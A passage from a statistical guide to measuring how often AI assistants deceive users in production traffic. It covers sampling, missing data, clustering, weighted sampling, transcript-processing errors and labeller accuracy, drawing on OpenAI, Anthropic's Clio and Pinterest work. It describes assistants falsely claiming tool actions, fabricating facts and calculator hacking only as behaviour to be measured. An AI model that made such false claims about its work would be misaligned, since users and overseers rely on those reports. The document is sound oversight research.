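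Software often records a failed label as a negative. Suppose this happened to 2,000 of the 399,400 unflagged turns in the running example, and 5% of those 2,000 were deceptive. They would contain 100 positives, which equals the audit table's estimate of all the positives the labeller missed. Dropping the failures from the count would change the flagged rate only from 150 to 151 per 100,000, so readers could not detect the problem from the published rate under either treatment. Counting the failures as negatives assumes that none is positive, while dropping them assumes that they resemble the turns with labels.

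Researchers also leave out some data on purpose. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* set a confidence threshold of 0.7 for its labelling model and calculated category shares only from conversations with complete, accepted labels. This excludes conversations labelled with low confidence, which shifts the shares if low confidence is more common in some categories than in others. Yan and colleagues ran a second toxicity detector only on messages in languages it supported, so its rates exclude other languages.

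The remedy is to keep failures as a separate group, rerun them with a different prompt or model, and have people read a random sample of whatever remains. Hansen and Hurwitz proposed a similar method for postal surveys in 1946, with interviewers visiting a random subsample of the people who had not replied. If people read 200 of the 2,000 failed turns, they would expect to find about 10 positives, giving an estimate of 100 with a standard error of about 31. The audit of 4,000 unflagged turns would include only about 20 of the failures, and its estimate of 100 has a standard error of about 100 because it rests on one transcript. Rerunning alone assumes that the replacement labeller makes errors at a similar rate. Human reading avoids that assumption, but a tired reader may also fail to label a transcript that was too long for a model.

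### Weighting and counting without reading

Weighting makes the included traffic resemble the whole. Survey weights usually rest on demographic details, as Sen and colleagues note, but an analyst of chat logs may have only the product, language, account type and kind of task. Suppose that coding makes up a tenth of the eligible turns and half of the missing ones:

| Kind of turn | Share of eligible turns | Share of missing turns | Estimated rate per 100,000 |
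|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding | 10% | 50% | 610 |
| Everything else | 90% | 50% | 60 |

The eligible rate is still 115. Across all traffic, coding makes up 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50%, or 18% of turns, so the weighted rate is 0.18 × 610 + 0.82 × 60, or 159.

This calculation assumes that, within each kind of turn, missing traffic has the same rate as included traffic. That would be doubtful if the missing coding turns came from an agent that works alone for an hour and the included ones from people pasting snippets into a chat. The developer also needs to know the mix of tasks in traffic it can't read, perhaps from billing records or tool logs. Weighting also makes the estimate noisier, because coding turns are a tenth of the sample but now account for more than two-thirds of the rate. It can fail even with good information. The Census Bureau weighted its survey by education and race, among other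 characteristics, and still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points.

Classifiers can produce finer weights. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* trained one to estimate the probability s that a conversation came from a target dataset rather than the other six, then chose conversations in proportion to s / (1 − s). Models trained on this selection predicted the target users' messages better than models trained on an equal number of random conversations. But training such a classifier requires examples from the target, and the developer has none from excluded traffic. Predicting what users write is also quite different from estimating how often the assistant deceives them.

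Measuring the excluded products directly requires a weaker assumption about behaviour. The developer can run the labeller inside a product and export only the counts, so that no analyst reads a conversation. Companies already study business traffic in roughly this way. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) reports task shares for ChatGPT Enterprise, which Williams and colleagues excluded. Microsoft's *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) classifies about 5.5 million sessions of M365 Copilot Chat. Anthropic gives outside researchers access to a tool that returns descriptions of groups of conversations and the number of conversations in each, but never the conversations themselves. These projects describe how people use AI, but the same arrangement could count deceptive turns.

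If nobody may read the flagged turns from an excluded product, the developer has to assume that the labeller errs as often there as it did in the audited product. That assumption may not hold, so a higher count of flags from a coding agent could reflect more deception or just more false alarms. The count would be far more useful if a few business customers agreed to have some turns read, even though volunteers may not be typical.

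Opted-out users are harder to reach. Depending on what the developer promised, it may still be able to include people who opted out of model training in aggregate safety counts. Another option is an outside panel, like the opt-in panel in the United States from which Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyses 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations. A panel that recorded each member's privacy settings could compare the rate among opted-out users with the rate among everyone else, so the missing rate could be estimated rather than guessed. The estimate would be sound only if opted-out people who join a panel resemble those who don't, and people who opted out because they value privacy are presumably the least likely to join.

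## Drawing a sample when the behaviour is rare

Even within the 80% of traffic that the developer can sample, a different random draw of 400,000 turns would have produced a different number of flags. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies from one draw to the next. For a rate p in n independent turns, it is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the same formula for test questions with right or wrong answers. When the behaviour is rare, 1 − p is so close to 1 that the standard error is the square root of the number of flags, divided by n. For the developer's 600 flags, that is 6.1 per 100,000.

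The standard error, as a share of the estimate, is one divided by the square root of the number of flags, whatever the sample size. It is 4% for 600 flags, 10% for 100 and 50% for four. A developer who wants a standard error of 10% needs about 100 flags, which takes 67,000 turns at a rate of 150 flags per 100,000 turns and 10 million turns at a rate of 1 per 100,000.

### Small counts and zero counts

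The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works well for 600 flags but is unreliable for only a few. An exact Poisson interval is safer because it includes every average count for which the observed count would not be unusually high or low.

| Flags observed | Usual interval | Exact interval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
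| 2 | −0.8 to 4.8 | 0.2 to 7.2 |
| 10 | 3.8 to 16.2 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 32 | 20.9 to 43.1 | 21.9 to 45.2 |
| 600 | 552 to 648 | 553 to 650 |

Dividing these counts by the sample size gives rates. GPT-5.4 had about 32 extremism flags in 700,000 turns, for an interval of 3.1 to 6.5 per 100,000. GPT-5.2 had about two in 200,000, for an interval of 0.1 to 3.6 per 100,000. In the running example, the audit found one missed turn among 4,000 unflagged turns, which gives an estimate of 25 per 100,000 and an interval of 0.6 to 139. The error bars on Williams and colleagues' charts of production rates show only one standard error, so even with large counts they would include the underlying rate only about two-thirds of the time.

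If the labeller flags none of n turns, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the flagged rate p, with 95% confidence, because the chance of seeing no flags, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Zero flags in 400,000 turns would rule out flagged rates above 0.75 per 100,000. If the readers had found no missed turns in their 4,000, the labeller could still have been missing 75 per 100,000.

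*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thorough the detection was. A labeller with 78% sensitivity would raise the limit from 0.75 to 0.96, and one that never recognised the behaviour would make the limit meaningless. The limit also depends heavily on sample size. A product with only 2,000 sampled turns and no flags gets an upper limit of 150 per 100,000, the same as the flagged rate for the whole sample. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a similar paradox in drug regulation, where the rule can assign an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has.

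Williams and colleagues also used Jeffreys smoothing to avoid dividing by zero when comparing rates, adding half an occurrence to each count and one turn to each sample. Zero flags in 200,000 turns then becomes a rate of 0.25 per 100,000, which is convenient for calculating ratios but isn't evidence that the behaviour happened.

### OpenAI's threshold for new behaviours

A search for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet defined needs a higher threshold than the rule of three. Before looking at GPT-5.4's production data, Williams and colleagues registered a hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in ChatGPT traffic above a detectable rate. They calculated that rate in four steps:

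1. The sample contains about 700,000 turns.
2. The automated search for new behaviours finds every type that occurs at least 10 times in the sample.
3. There are at most 10 new types, and the chance of missing any type above the threshold should be at most 5% in total, so each type gets 0.5%.
4. The threshold is the rate at which a type has a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times.

A type has to have an expected count of 20 to meet the last condition, and 20 in 700,000 is 2.86 per 100,000. Changing the requirements shows where this number comes from:

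| Occurrences required | New types allowed for | Expected count needed | Threshold per 100,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.3 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1 | 15.7 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 10 | 20.0 | 2.86 |

The first row applies the rule of three. Most of the increase comes from requiring 10 occurrences to allow for an imperfect search.

The search found no new type in GPT-5.4's traffic. This supports the hypothesis only if, as the second step assumes, the search misses no type that occurs 10 or more times. If the search recognised only half of all occurrences and needed to recognise 10, the threshold would double to 5.7. The evidence for the assumption is one retrospective case, in which the search would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because calculator hacking was relatively common.

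The calculation also treats occurrences as independent. If they instead came in groups of four, each group from one user, an expected count of 20 would mean five expected groups, and the chance of seeing fewer than 10 occurrences would rise from 0.5% to 12%.

### Several turns from the same user

Turns from the same user tend to resemble each other. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that individuals changed their habits very little over six months. Someone who often asks for test runs will probably keep asking, which gives the assistant repeated chances to report a test run that never happened.

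The design effect is the factor by which such clustering multiplies the variance of the estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of sampled turns per user (or per conversation) and r is the correlation between turns within that cluster. For a rare behaviour, r is approximately the chance that the labeller would flag one of a user's turns, given that it flagged another.

Suppose the 400,000 turns came from 100,000 users with four turns each, and r is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.05, or 1.15, and the standard error rises only from 6.1 to 6.6 per 100,000. But real users differ enormously in how much they use a chatbot. When Hicke and Tomlinson cleaned WildChat, they removed 3,099 internet addresses that looked shared, fewer than 0.2% of all addresses, and lost about a fifth of the conversations. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*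 gives a version of the formula for clusters of unequal size:

design effect = 1 + ((CV² + 1) × m − 1) × r

CV is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. If the CV is 3 in the example, the design effect is 2.95 and the standard error is 10.5.

Small correlations also matter when clusters are large. The *German health interview and examination survey for adults (DEGS)* planned for correlations between 0.005 and 0.036 among people examined in the same place. With 40 people per place, these give design effects of 1.2 to 2.4. Miller found much stronger clustering in a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, where accounting for the passages tripled the standard error.

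Once the labels are in, the developer doesn't have to guess r. For a rare behaviour, Miller's formula for clustered data reduces approximately to the square root of the sum of each user's squared number of flags, divided by n. The same 600 flags can then give very different intervals:

| Source of the 600 flags | Standard error per 100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| 600 users, one flag each | 6.1 | 138 to 162 |
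| 200 users, three flags each | 10.6 | 129 to 171 |
| 40 users, 15 flags each | 23.7 | 104 to 196 |

A user-level bootstrap does the same job by simulation and also works for more complicated estimates. The analyst draws users at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original sample, keeps all of each user's sampled turns, and recalculates the rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated rates form the interval. Resampling individual turns would give roughly the top row of the table in all three cases, because it breaks up the clusters. If only two or three users produced all the flags, even the user-level version is unreliable, because the flags in every resample come from those same few people.

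Spreading the sample out is the simplest remedy. The German survey's planners note that adding places is more efficient than examining more people in each. For chat logs, this means labelling single turns from many conversations. If the developer labelled 20,000 whole conversations of 20 turns each and r within a conversation were 0.1, the design effect would be 2.9. Taking exactly one turn from each user would overrepresent light users unless the analyst weighted each turn by its user's total number of turns.

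### Sampling suspicious turns more often

Weights also allow the developer to label more of the turns that are likely to be positive without inflating the rate. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run a cheap classifier over all eligible traffic and give each turn a score.
2. Assign every turn a chance of selection that rises with its score and is never zero.
3. Draw the sample and have the labeller judge each turn, ignoring the score.
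4. Weight each sampled turn by one divided by its chance of selection.
5. Divide the total weight of the flagged turns by the total weight of all sampled turns.

Suppose the eligible traffic is 100 million turns, and a classifier puts 1% of them in a high-score group that contains 60% of the turns the labeller would flag. The developer samples 40,000 of the million high-score turns, so each has a weight of 25, and 360,000 of the other 99 million, each with a weight of 275. The labeller should flag about 3,600 turns in the first sample and 218 in the second. The weighted total is 3,600 × 25 + 218 × 275, or about 150,000 turns, which is again 150 per 100,000. The standard error falls from 6.1 to 4.3 per 100,000. A simple random sample would need about 800,000 labels to match that.

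Going further in the same direction makes the estimate worse:

| Share of the 400,000 labels spent on high scores | Expected flags | Standard error per 100,000 | Effective sample size |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 600 | 6.0 | 400,000 |
| 10% | 3,818 | 4.3 | 367,000 |
| 50% | 18,121 | 5.5 | 204,000 |
| 90% | 32,424 | 12.2 | 41,000 |

The design in the bottom row yields over 50 times as many flags as the one in the top row, but its standard error is twice as large. Two-fifths of the flagged rate comes from low-score turns, and the bottom-row design provides too few labels on those turns to measure their contribution.

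The last column gives the effective sample size, using a formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish: the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. *Developing the design of a continuous national health survey for New Zealand* applies Kish's equivalent rule that unequal weights multiply the variance by one plus their squared coefficient of variation. Effective sample size is useful for detecting uneven weights but is a poor guide to precision here. It falls from the first row to the second even though the estimate improves, because Kish's formula does not account for the relationship between the weights and the behaviour.

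*Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) also shows that a sampling method that finds few failures can still estimate their rate accurately. The study tested DistilBERT, a small language model, on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. On one dataset, a sample of 200 labelled answers that favoured low-confidence ones contained about 85 errors, compared with 17 in a simple random sample. Yet on the largest dataset, simple random sampling was among the most accurate methods for estimating the error rate. The model was wrong 8% to 11% of the time, so a random sample already contained plenty of errors. Weighting the sample towards likely cases helps more when the behaviour is rarer.

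### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for more than a year to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) defines the rate as the share of a day's views that went to violating items, so an item with a million views counts a million times as much as an item with one.

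The system gives each item viewed that day a sampling weight:

sampling weight = viewsᵛ × (scoreᵍ + ε)

The score comes from the company's existing safety models, and an item without one gets, for example, the day's median. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance above zero. Pinterest sets both exponents, v and g, to 1. An item's chance of selection on each draw, p, is its sampling weight divided by the total for all items. A language model then labels the sampled items under a prompt that policy experts have reviewed, and the system calculates a Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimate:

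estimated rate = Σ(views × label / p) / Σ(views / p)

The label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Ignoring ε, p is proportional to views times score, so the views cancel within each term. Each sampled item's label is therefore weighted in inverse proportion to the item's score. A violation with a score of 0.1 adds nine times as much to the estimate as one with a score of 0.9.

Each daily estimate has a 95% interval. The standard error is based on the spread of (views × label − estimated rate × views) / p across the sample, and the analysts also bootstrap the sampled items in case a few large weights distort that standard error. The system stores each sampled item's views by country, part of the app and age of content, so the analysts can estimate rates for all of these groups from one sample.

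| Policy area | Labels per day | Positives in the sample, relative to sampling by views alone | Smallest detectable weekly change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0 times | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 11.4 times | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 10.8 times | 5.0% |

The last column gives the change between two seven-day averages that the system would detect 80% of the time, relative to the area's average rate. Under Dobi and colleagues' planning formula, which treats daily errors as independent, this change is about 0.76 times the half-width of the daily interval. Area A's daily interval would then be about plus or minus 8% of its rate, the same precision as a simple random sample with about 620 positives, which is close to the running example's 600 flags.

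Pinterest keeps the actual rates for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders can't check these figures against them. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) does report some intervals from the same kind of estimator. One content category made up 3.61% of views in an experiment's control group, with an interval of 3.40% to 3.82%. A simple random sample of about 30,000 views would be equally precise, but this category is 24 times as common as the flags in the running example.

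Xu and colleagues also divide the cheap scores into buckets, estimate the rate in each bucket once from labelled data, and apply those rates to the mix of scores in every experiment. The resulting interval contained the language model's estimate in 92% of about 300 checks. The method is less convincing when an experiment changes what a score means. In a test that removed items with high scores, it estimated falls of 1.03 and 0.49 percentage points in two categories, while direct labelling gave 0.70 and 0.31.

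### When one turn dominates the estimate

Suppose the developer can label only 10,000 turns, and samples 9,000 from the high-score turns and 1,000 from the rest. The labeller should flag about 810 of the high-score turns, which together add 90 per 100,000 to the estimated rate. Each sampled low-score turn represents 99,000 turns, so a single flag among them adds 99 per 100,000.

| Low-score turns flagged | Probability | Estimate per 100,000 |
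|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 55% | 90 |
| 1 | 33% | 189 |
| 2 or more | 12% | 288 or more |

The estimates average 150, but none is close to 150. If one low-score turn is positive, it supplies more than half the estimate, and the other 810 flags supply the rest. The most likely outcome is that no low-score turn is flagged, which is arguably worse because the usual interval would run from about 84 to 96 and look very precise.

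Dobi and colleagues produced the same failure in a simulation with 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations, and 10,000 labels per trial. Raising the exponent on the score from 0, where the scores are ignored, to 1 made the interval 46% narrower. At an exponent of 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1, and wider than at 0. The effective sample size had fallen to about 100, and a few extreme weights dominated every estimate. A poor classifier did less damage than a high exponent. When the simulated scores were much worse at separating violations from other items, the interval widened by 63% but the estimates stayed unbiased.

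A heavily weighted flag may also be a labelling mistake, so Pinterest sends the most influential positives to experts before it accepts an alert as real. This is sensible, but Dobi and colleagues are particularly suspicious of upward jumps. If analysts corrected labels only on days when the rate rose, the published series would be too low. Reviewing influential flags by a fixed rule, whether the rate rises or falls, would avoid this bias.

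A developer measuring deception would gain less from the method than Pinterest does. Each chat turn usually has one reader, so there are no widely viewed items to prioritise, and there may be no existing classifier for false claims about work. Scoring every turn could also cost too much. If the classifier cost a hundredth as much per turn as the labeller, scoring 100 million turns would cost as much as a million labels. Adding those labels to a simple random sample of 400,000 would reduce the standard error to 3.3, compared with 4.3 from weighted sampling. The developer could instead score a random subset of the traffic, or use signals that cost almost nothing, such as a reply that mentions a test when the log shows no tool call.

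The case for weighting is stronger for very rare and serious failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million, and they suggest stratified sampling with a correction for the skew. But the classifier would then have to recognise a failure that its developers may never have seen, and any cases it scored as ordinary would be as hard to find as before.

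## Errors from preparing transcripts and handling results

Even a well-drawn sample gives the wrong rate if software damages the transcripts before the labeller reads them, or if someone mishandles the counts afterwards. Both are processing errors. Human readers in an audit often miss damage to the transcripts because they receive the same text as the labeller. Suppose the preparation removes the decisive evidence from one in ten deceptive turns in the running example. The labeller and the readers would both treat those turns as honest, and the audit would give a rate of 115 per 100,000, although the rate on the original transcripts was 128.

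### Preparing the text

In a hypothetical conversation, a programmer works with the assistant in Mandarin for 60 turns. Near the end, the assistant says it emailed the test results to a colleague, Li Na, but the tool log shows that it sent them to Wang Fang. Under the specification, this turn counts as deceptive because intent is irrelevant and the user may rely on the claim.

The developer's software first removes personal details. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, for example, is a model that processes a whole text in one pass and marks any text in a fixed set of private categories. If the software replaces both colleagues' names with the same placeholder, the contradiction disappears. Numbered placeholders would preserve it only if the numbering is consistent. Giving one person two numbers would create a contradiction in an honest conversation.

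Translation can change the label too. Mandarin verbs do not change with tense, so a translator may turn "I have sent the results" into "I will send the results" if the sentence has few other clues about timing. The specification excludes stated plans, so the labeller would not flag the turn.

Shortening a long chat tends to cause the opposite error. For example, OpenAI's 2025 usage study gave its labeller each message with only the previous 10 messages as context. If the tool log falls outside that window, the labeller has no record of the action behind a claim, and the specification counts such a claim as deceptive. The labeller would flag the email to Li Na correctly but for the wrong reason, and it would also flag honest claims. If such cuts caused false flags on only three turns in every 10,000, they would account for 120 of the running example's 240 false flags, and preventing them would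 raise precision from 60% to 75%. The developer could keep all tool calls and outputs and shorten only the surrounding conversation.

Replacing the transcript with a summary is even riskier. A model summarising this conversation would probably write that the assistant sent the test results to a colleague, which repeats the false claim as fact.

### Choosing turns and removing duplicates

Williams and colleagues labelled only the final turn of each simulation. That turn answered a randomly chosen user message, so longer conversations were more likely to be selected. An analyst who instead samples whole conversations and labels the last turn of each gives a two-turn chat the same weight as a 20-turn one.

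Suppose there are ten two-turn chats for every 20-turn chat, so each kind supplies half of all turns, and the rates of deception are 30 per 100,000 turns in the short chats and 200 in the long ones. The rate across all turns is 115, but labelling one turn per conversation gives about 45. Weighting each conversation by its number of turns would fix this. It would not correct for last turns being unusual, perhaps because users leave when they finish a task or lose patience.

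Removing duplicates can distort the rate as well. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) removed exact duplicates from a WildChat collection, reducing it from 3,199,860 to 2,869,082 conversations. A later filter for frequently repeated phrases cut the English conversations from 1,016,665 to 247,830. This may suit a project that trains models to imitate users, but a misbehaviour rate measured on the remaining quarter would mainly reflect unusual requests.

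If the developer in the running example deleted 40,000 repeated greetings, none of them flagged, the flagged rate would rise from 150 to 167 per 100,000. Two users who send the same message are both part of the traffic, so the developer should delete a turn only if the system logged the same event twice.

### Labelling without the model's reasoning

Preparation may also remove the model's written reasoning, which outside researchers usually cannot obtain. Williams and colleagues tested how removing it affects estimates for the misalignment categories, such as Lying About Tools. They had each of three GPT-5 models write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations, labelled the replies with and without the reasoning, and compared the rates with those in production. The mean error was a factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant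 (p = 0.115).

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) included more models and reported an average error of 3.6 with reasoning and 4.0 without. But for concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled when the reasoning was left out. That makes sense, because a labeller can more easily tell that a model hid its doubts if it can read them in the reasoning.

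I would not take the non-significant result as evidence that reasoning is unimportant.

The test covered fewer than ten categories, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Much of the error also comes from differences between WildChat and production traffic. Label changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in a rate. Counting the individual replies whose labels change would be a more direct test. Reasoning should matter less for the running example, because its definition relies on claims and tool logs.

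### Clio, from conversation to cluster

Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without showing them to researchers, now called Anthropic Insights, was originally named Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process with six main steps:

1. Extract attributes, which they call facets, from each conversation. Software counts the turns, for instance, while a Claude model describes the user's request in at most two English sentences, without proper nouns.
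2. Convert each description into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and group similar lists into clusters with an algorithm called k-means.
3. Discard clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. Have Claude name and describe each remaining cluster, using 50 descriptions from inside it and the 50 nearest from outside.
5. Have another Claude prompt, the privacy auditor, remove clusters whose names or descriptions still contain private information.
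6. Arrange the clusters into a hierarchy of broader topics.

For safety investigations, Anthropic skips the minimum sizes and the auditor, and restricts the results to a few authorised staff.

Tamkin and colleagues tested individual steps and the whole process:

| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People checked summaries | 100 random conversations and 100 flagged as potentially harmful | 93% and 98% accurate |
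| People checked cluster assignments | 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters | About 3% of each cluster did not clearly belong |
| Recovery of known ordinary topics | 19,476 synthetic conversations in 20 categories | 94% accurate |
| Recovery of known concerning topics | 19,488 synthetic conversations in 18 categories | 84% accurate |

The two recovery tests were easier than normal use in one respect, because the researchers gave Clio the correct broad categories and it only had to assign clusters to them. Accuracy on ordinary topics varied little by language, from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. But recognising that a conversation is about software is much easier than noticing a false claim about a test. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing these accuracy figures for questions about model behaviour, which the original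 tests did not cover.

The summaries most often failed by omitting requests from long conversations about several topics. Even with perfect summaries, topic clusters would be a poor way to find deception. With 100 conversations per cluster and one sampled turn from each, an average cluster would contain about 0.1 deceptive turns. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for identifying rare behaviours.

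Cluster sizes are also unstable, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics. Anthropic recommends using questions with fixed answers to measure how common something is, and clusters to explore the conversations that received each answer.

### Withholding small groups

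Suppose the developer publishes its 600 flags by type of task. Eight large groups contain 540 flags, and 12 small groups contain five each. If the developer withholds every group with fewer than ten flags, a reader who adds up the table gets 540, or 135 per 100,000 instead of 150. The developer can avoid this error by publishing the overall total or combining the small groups into an "other" row. But if the table gives the total and withholds only one group, anyone can work out the missing count by subtraction.

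Clio's outputs have similar gaps. Anthropic drops some small clusters and merges others, so a published cluster may combine unrelated activities. In three studies by outside researchers, Anthropic staff also redacted or removed clusters containing 3.0% to 4.3% of conversations. This range excludes one question that they withdrew because they suspected its wording had produced misleading results. Some of the redacted clusters described ways around Claude's safeguards, so these losses were not random.

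*Urania* (2025) offers a more formal alternative based on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the published results. It adds random noise to the cluster counts. Noise with a standard deviation of 14 flags would raise the standard error of the developer's overall rate only from 6.1 to 7.1 per 100,000, but it would overwhelm the count for a group with five flags. Small groups can still disappear from the results, because existing methods typically publish only the categories that pass a private selection step (*SHIP*, 2026).

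### Two mistakes in OpenAI's analysis

People can introduce errors after labelling. Williams and colleagues disclosed two such errors in their test of whether simulated conversations could forecast GPT-5.4's rates. They compared these forecasts with forecasts from two simpler methods: assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would not change, and extrapolating from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour.

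For the first comparison, someone mistyped GPT-5.2's rate of Fabricated Facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. GPT-5.4's rate was 322.3, so the error made an increase of a fifth look like a more than fourfold one. It also made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. For the second comparison, a coding error weakened the estimates from Challenging Prompts.

| Comparison | Result | Before correction | After correction |
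|---|---|---:|---:|
| Simulation against no change | Categories in which simulation scored better | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| | p-value | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Simulation against Challenging Prompts | Categories in which simulation scored better | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| | p-value | 0.006 | 0.047 |

The first correction also moved the average score from slightly favouring simulation to slightly favouring no change. Recalculating the Fabricated Facts score with each figure shows that the one wrong number accounts for almost all of the shift. Williams and colleagues made both corrections after seeing GPT-5.4's actual rates, so they do not treat the 0.047 as confirming their hypothesis.

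Both mistakes favoured OpenAI's own method. Researchers are more likely to recheck a disappointing result than a welcome one, so errors like these can easily go unnoticed.

### Finding processing errors

The developer can check for these errors by planting transcripts with known answers at the start of the process and seeing whether they reach the final table correctly. The planted set could contain 50 deceptive conversations and 50 honest ones, including long chats, several languages and claims that depend on names. If the labeller flags 40 of the deceptive conversations in their original form but only 30 after preparation, the preparation is probably hiding evidence. The developer must remove the planted cases before calculating the rate, since 50 extra flags would add 12.5 per 100,000.

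To test Clio's privacy auditor, Tamkin and colleagues planted fictional private details in 630 cluster descriptions and mixed them with 607 clean ones. The auditor classified 98% correctly. Such tests cover only the problems their designers imagine, and the planted material may itself be faulty. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that Claude's reluctance to write about harmful subjects lowered the quality of the concerning conversations it wrote, which would explain part of the drop to 84%.

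The developer can measure how a step such as redaction affects results on real traffic by labelling the same turns before and after it. Suppose the developer relabels all 400,000 turns without redaction, and 120 gain a flag while 40 lose one. Redaction has then lowered the flagged rate by 20 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 3.2. Comparing two separate samples of that size would give a standard error of about 8.7. The developer should also label the redacted text twice, because some labels will change from run to run even when the text does not.

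This comparison needs access to the original text, but software can run it in a secure environment and export only the counts. Testing on public data is a weaker substitute. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, where nobody could read the transcripts to catch the mistake.

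To catch clerical errors, a second person should recompute the published figures from the stored labels, using separate code. At every step, the number of turns kept and removed should add up to the number that entered. Tamkin and colleagues, for example, report 183 higher-level clusters, with 100 from random conversations and 84 from flagged ones, but these add up to 184. Their sample sizes for 15 languages do add up to the stated 19,476. The second person should also read the exact prompt that the labeller received. An earlier version of Clio's privacy auditor prompt had "scontentummary" in place of "content", which checking the totals would not reveal.

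## Measuring how often the labeller is wrong

Even with an intact transcript, a labeller can flag an honest turn or miss a deceptive one. The flagged rate combines both kinds of mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first term is the share of all turns that are deceptive and flagged, and the second is the share that are honest and flagged. In the running example, the labeller flags about 90 of the 115 deceptive turns per 100,000 (78%) and about 60 of the 99,885 honest ones (0.06%), for a total of 150. An analyst who knows the sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation for the true rate, but when the behaviour is rare, a small error in the specificity can make the answer badly wrong.

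Specificity matters so much because nearly all turns are honest. Suppose the true rate is 5 per 100,000. A labeller with 99.99% specificity wrongly flags one honest turn in 10,000, or about 10 per 100,000 turns, which is twice the number of real cases. The table shows other values, with sensitivity held at 78% and all rates per 100,000 turns.

| Specificity | Real cases flagged | False flags | Flagged rate | Precision |
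|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99.9% | 3.9 | 100 | 103.9 | 4% |
| 99.99% | 3.9 | 10 | 13.9 | 28% |
| 99.999% | 3.9 | 1 | 4.9 | 80% |

Raising sensitivity from 78% to 100% would add only 1.1 flags to any row. The flagged rate in the bottom row is almost exactly right only because one false flag happens to offset 1.1 missed cases.

High specificity is weak evidence that the flags are correct. GPT-5.4's extremism rate of 4.6 per 100,000 implies a specificity of at least 99.995%, even if every flag is a mistake, because false flags cannot outnumber all flags. The false-positive rate also limits how low the flagged rate can go. If the developer's assistant never deceived anyone, the labeller would still flag about 60 turns per 100,000 as deceptive.

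### Why accuracy and kappa hide the problem

Overall accuracy is the share of items that the labeller gets right. It is 99.915% in the running example, but a labeller that never flagged anything would score 99.885%. At a true rate of 5 per 100,000, never flagging would score 99.995%, higher than the developer's labeller at about 99.94%. Never flagging gives higher accuracy than a labeller whenever more than half of that labeller's flags are wrong.

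Researchers often report Cohen's kappa as well, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The value depends on the mix of items in the test. Suppose the developer tests two labellers on 100 deceptive and 100 honest turns, and both have a sensitivity of 78%:

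| Specificity | False flags expected in the test | Kappa in the test | Flagged rate in traffic per 100,000 | Precision in traffic |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 1 | 0.77 | 1,089 | 8% |
| 99.94% | 0.06 | 0.78 | 150 | 60% |

The two labellers differ by one wrong answer in 200 in the test, a difference that chance could easily hide. In deployment traffic, one labeller's flagged rate is seven times the other's.

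Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, considers single-number summaries useful for choosing between prompts but less informative about a labeller's errors. One such summary is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. The developer's labeller has an F1 of 0.68. A labeller with 78% precision and 60% sensitivity would have the same F1, but its flagged rate would be 88 per 100,000, below the true rate of 115. A simple identity explains the difference:

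flagged rate / true rate = sensitivity / precision

The flagged rate is too high when sensitivity exceeds precision and too low when precision exceeds sensitivity. A validation should therefore report both figures.

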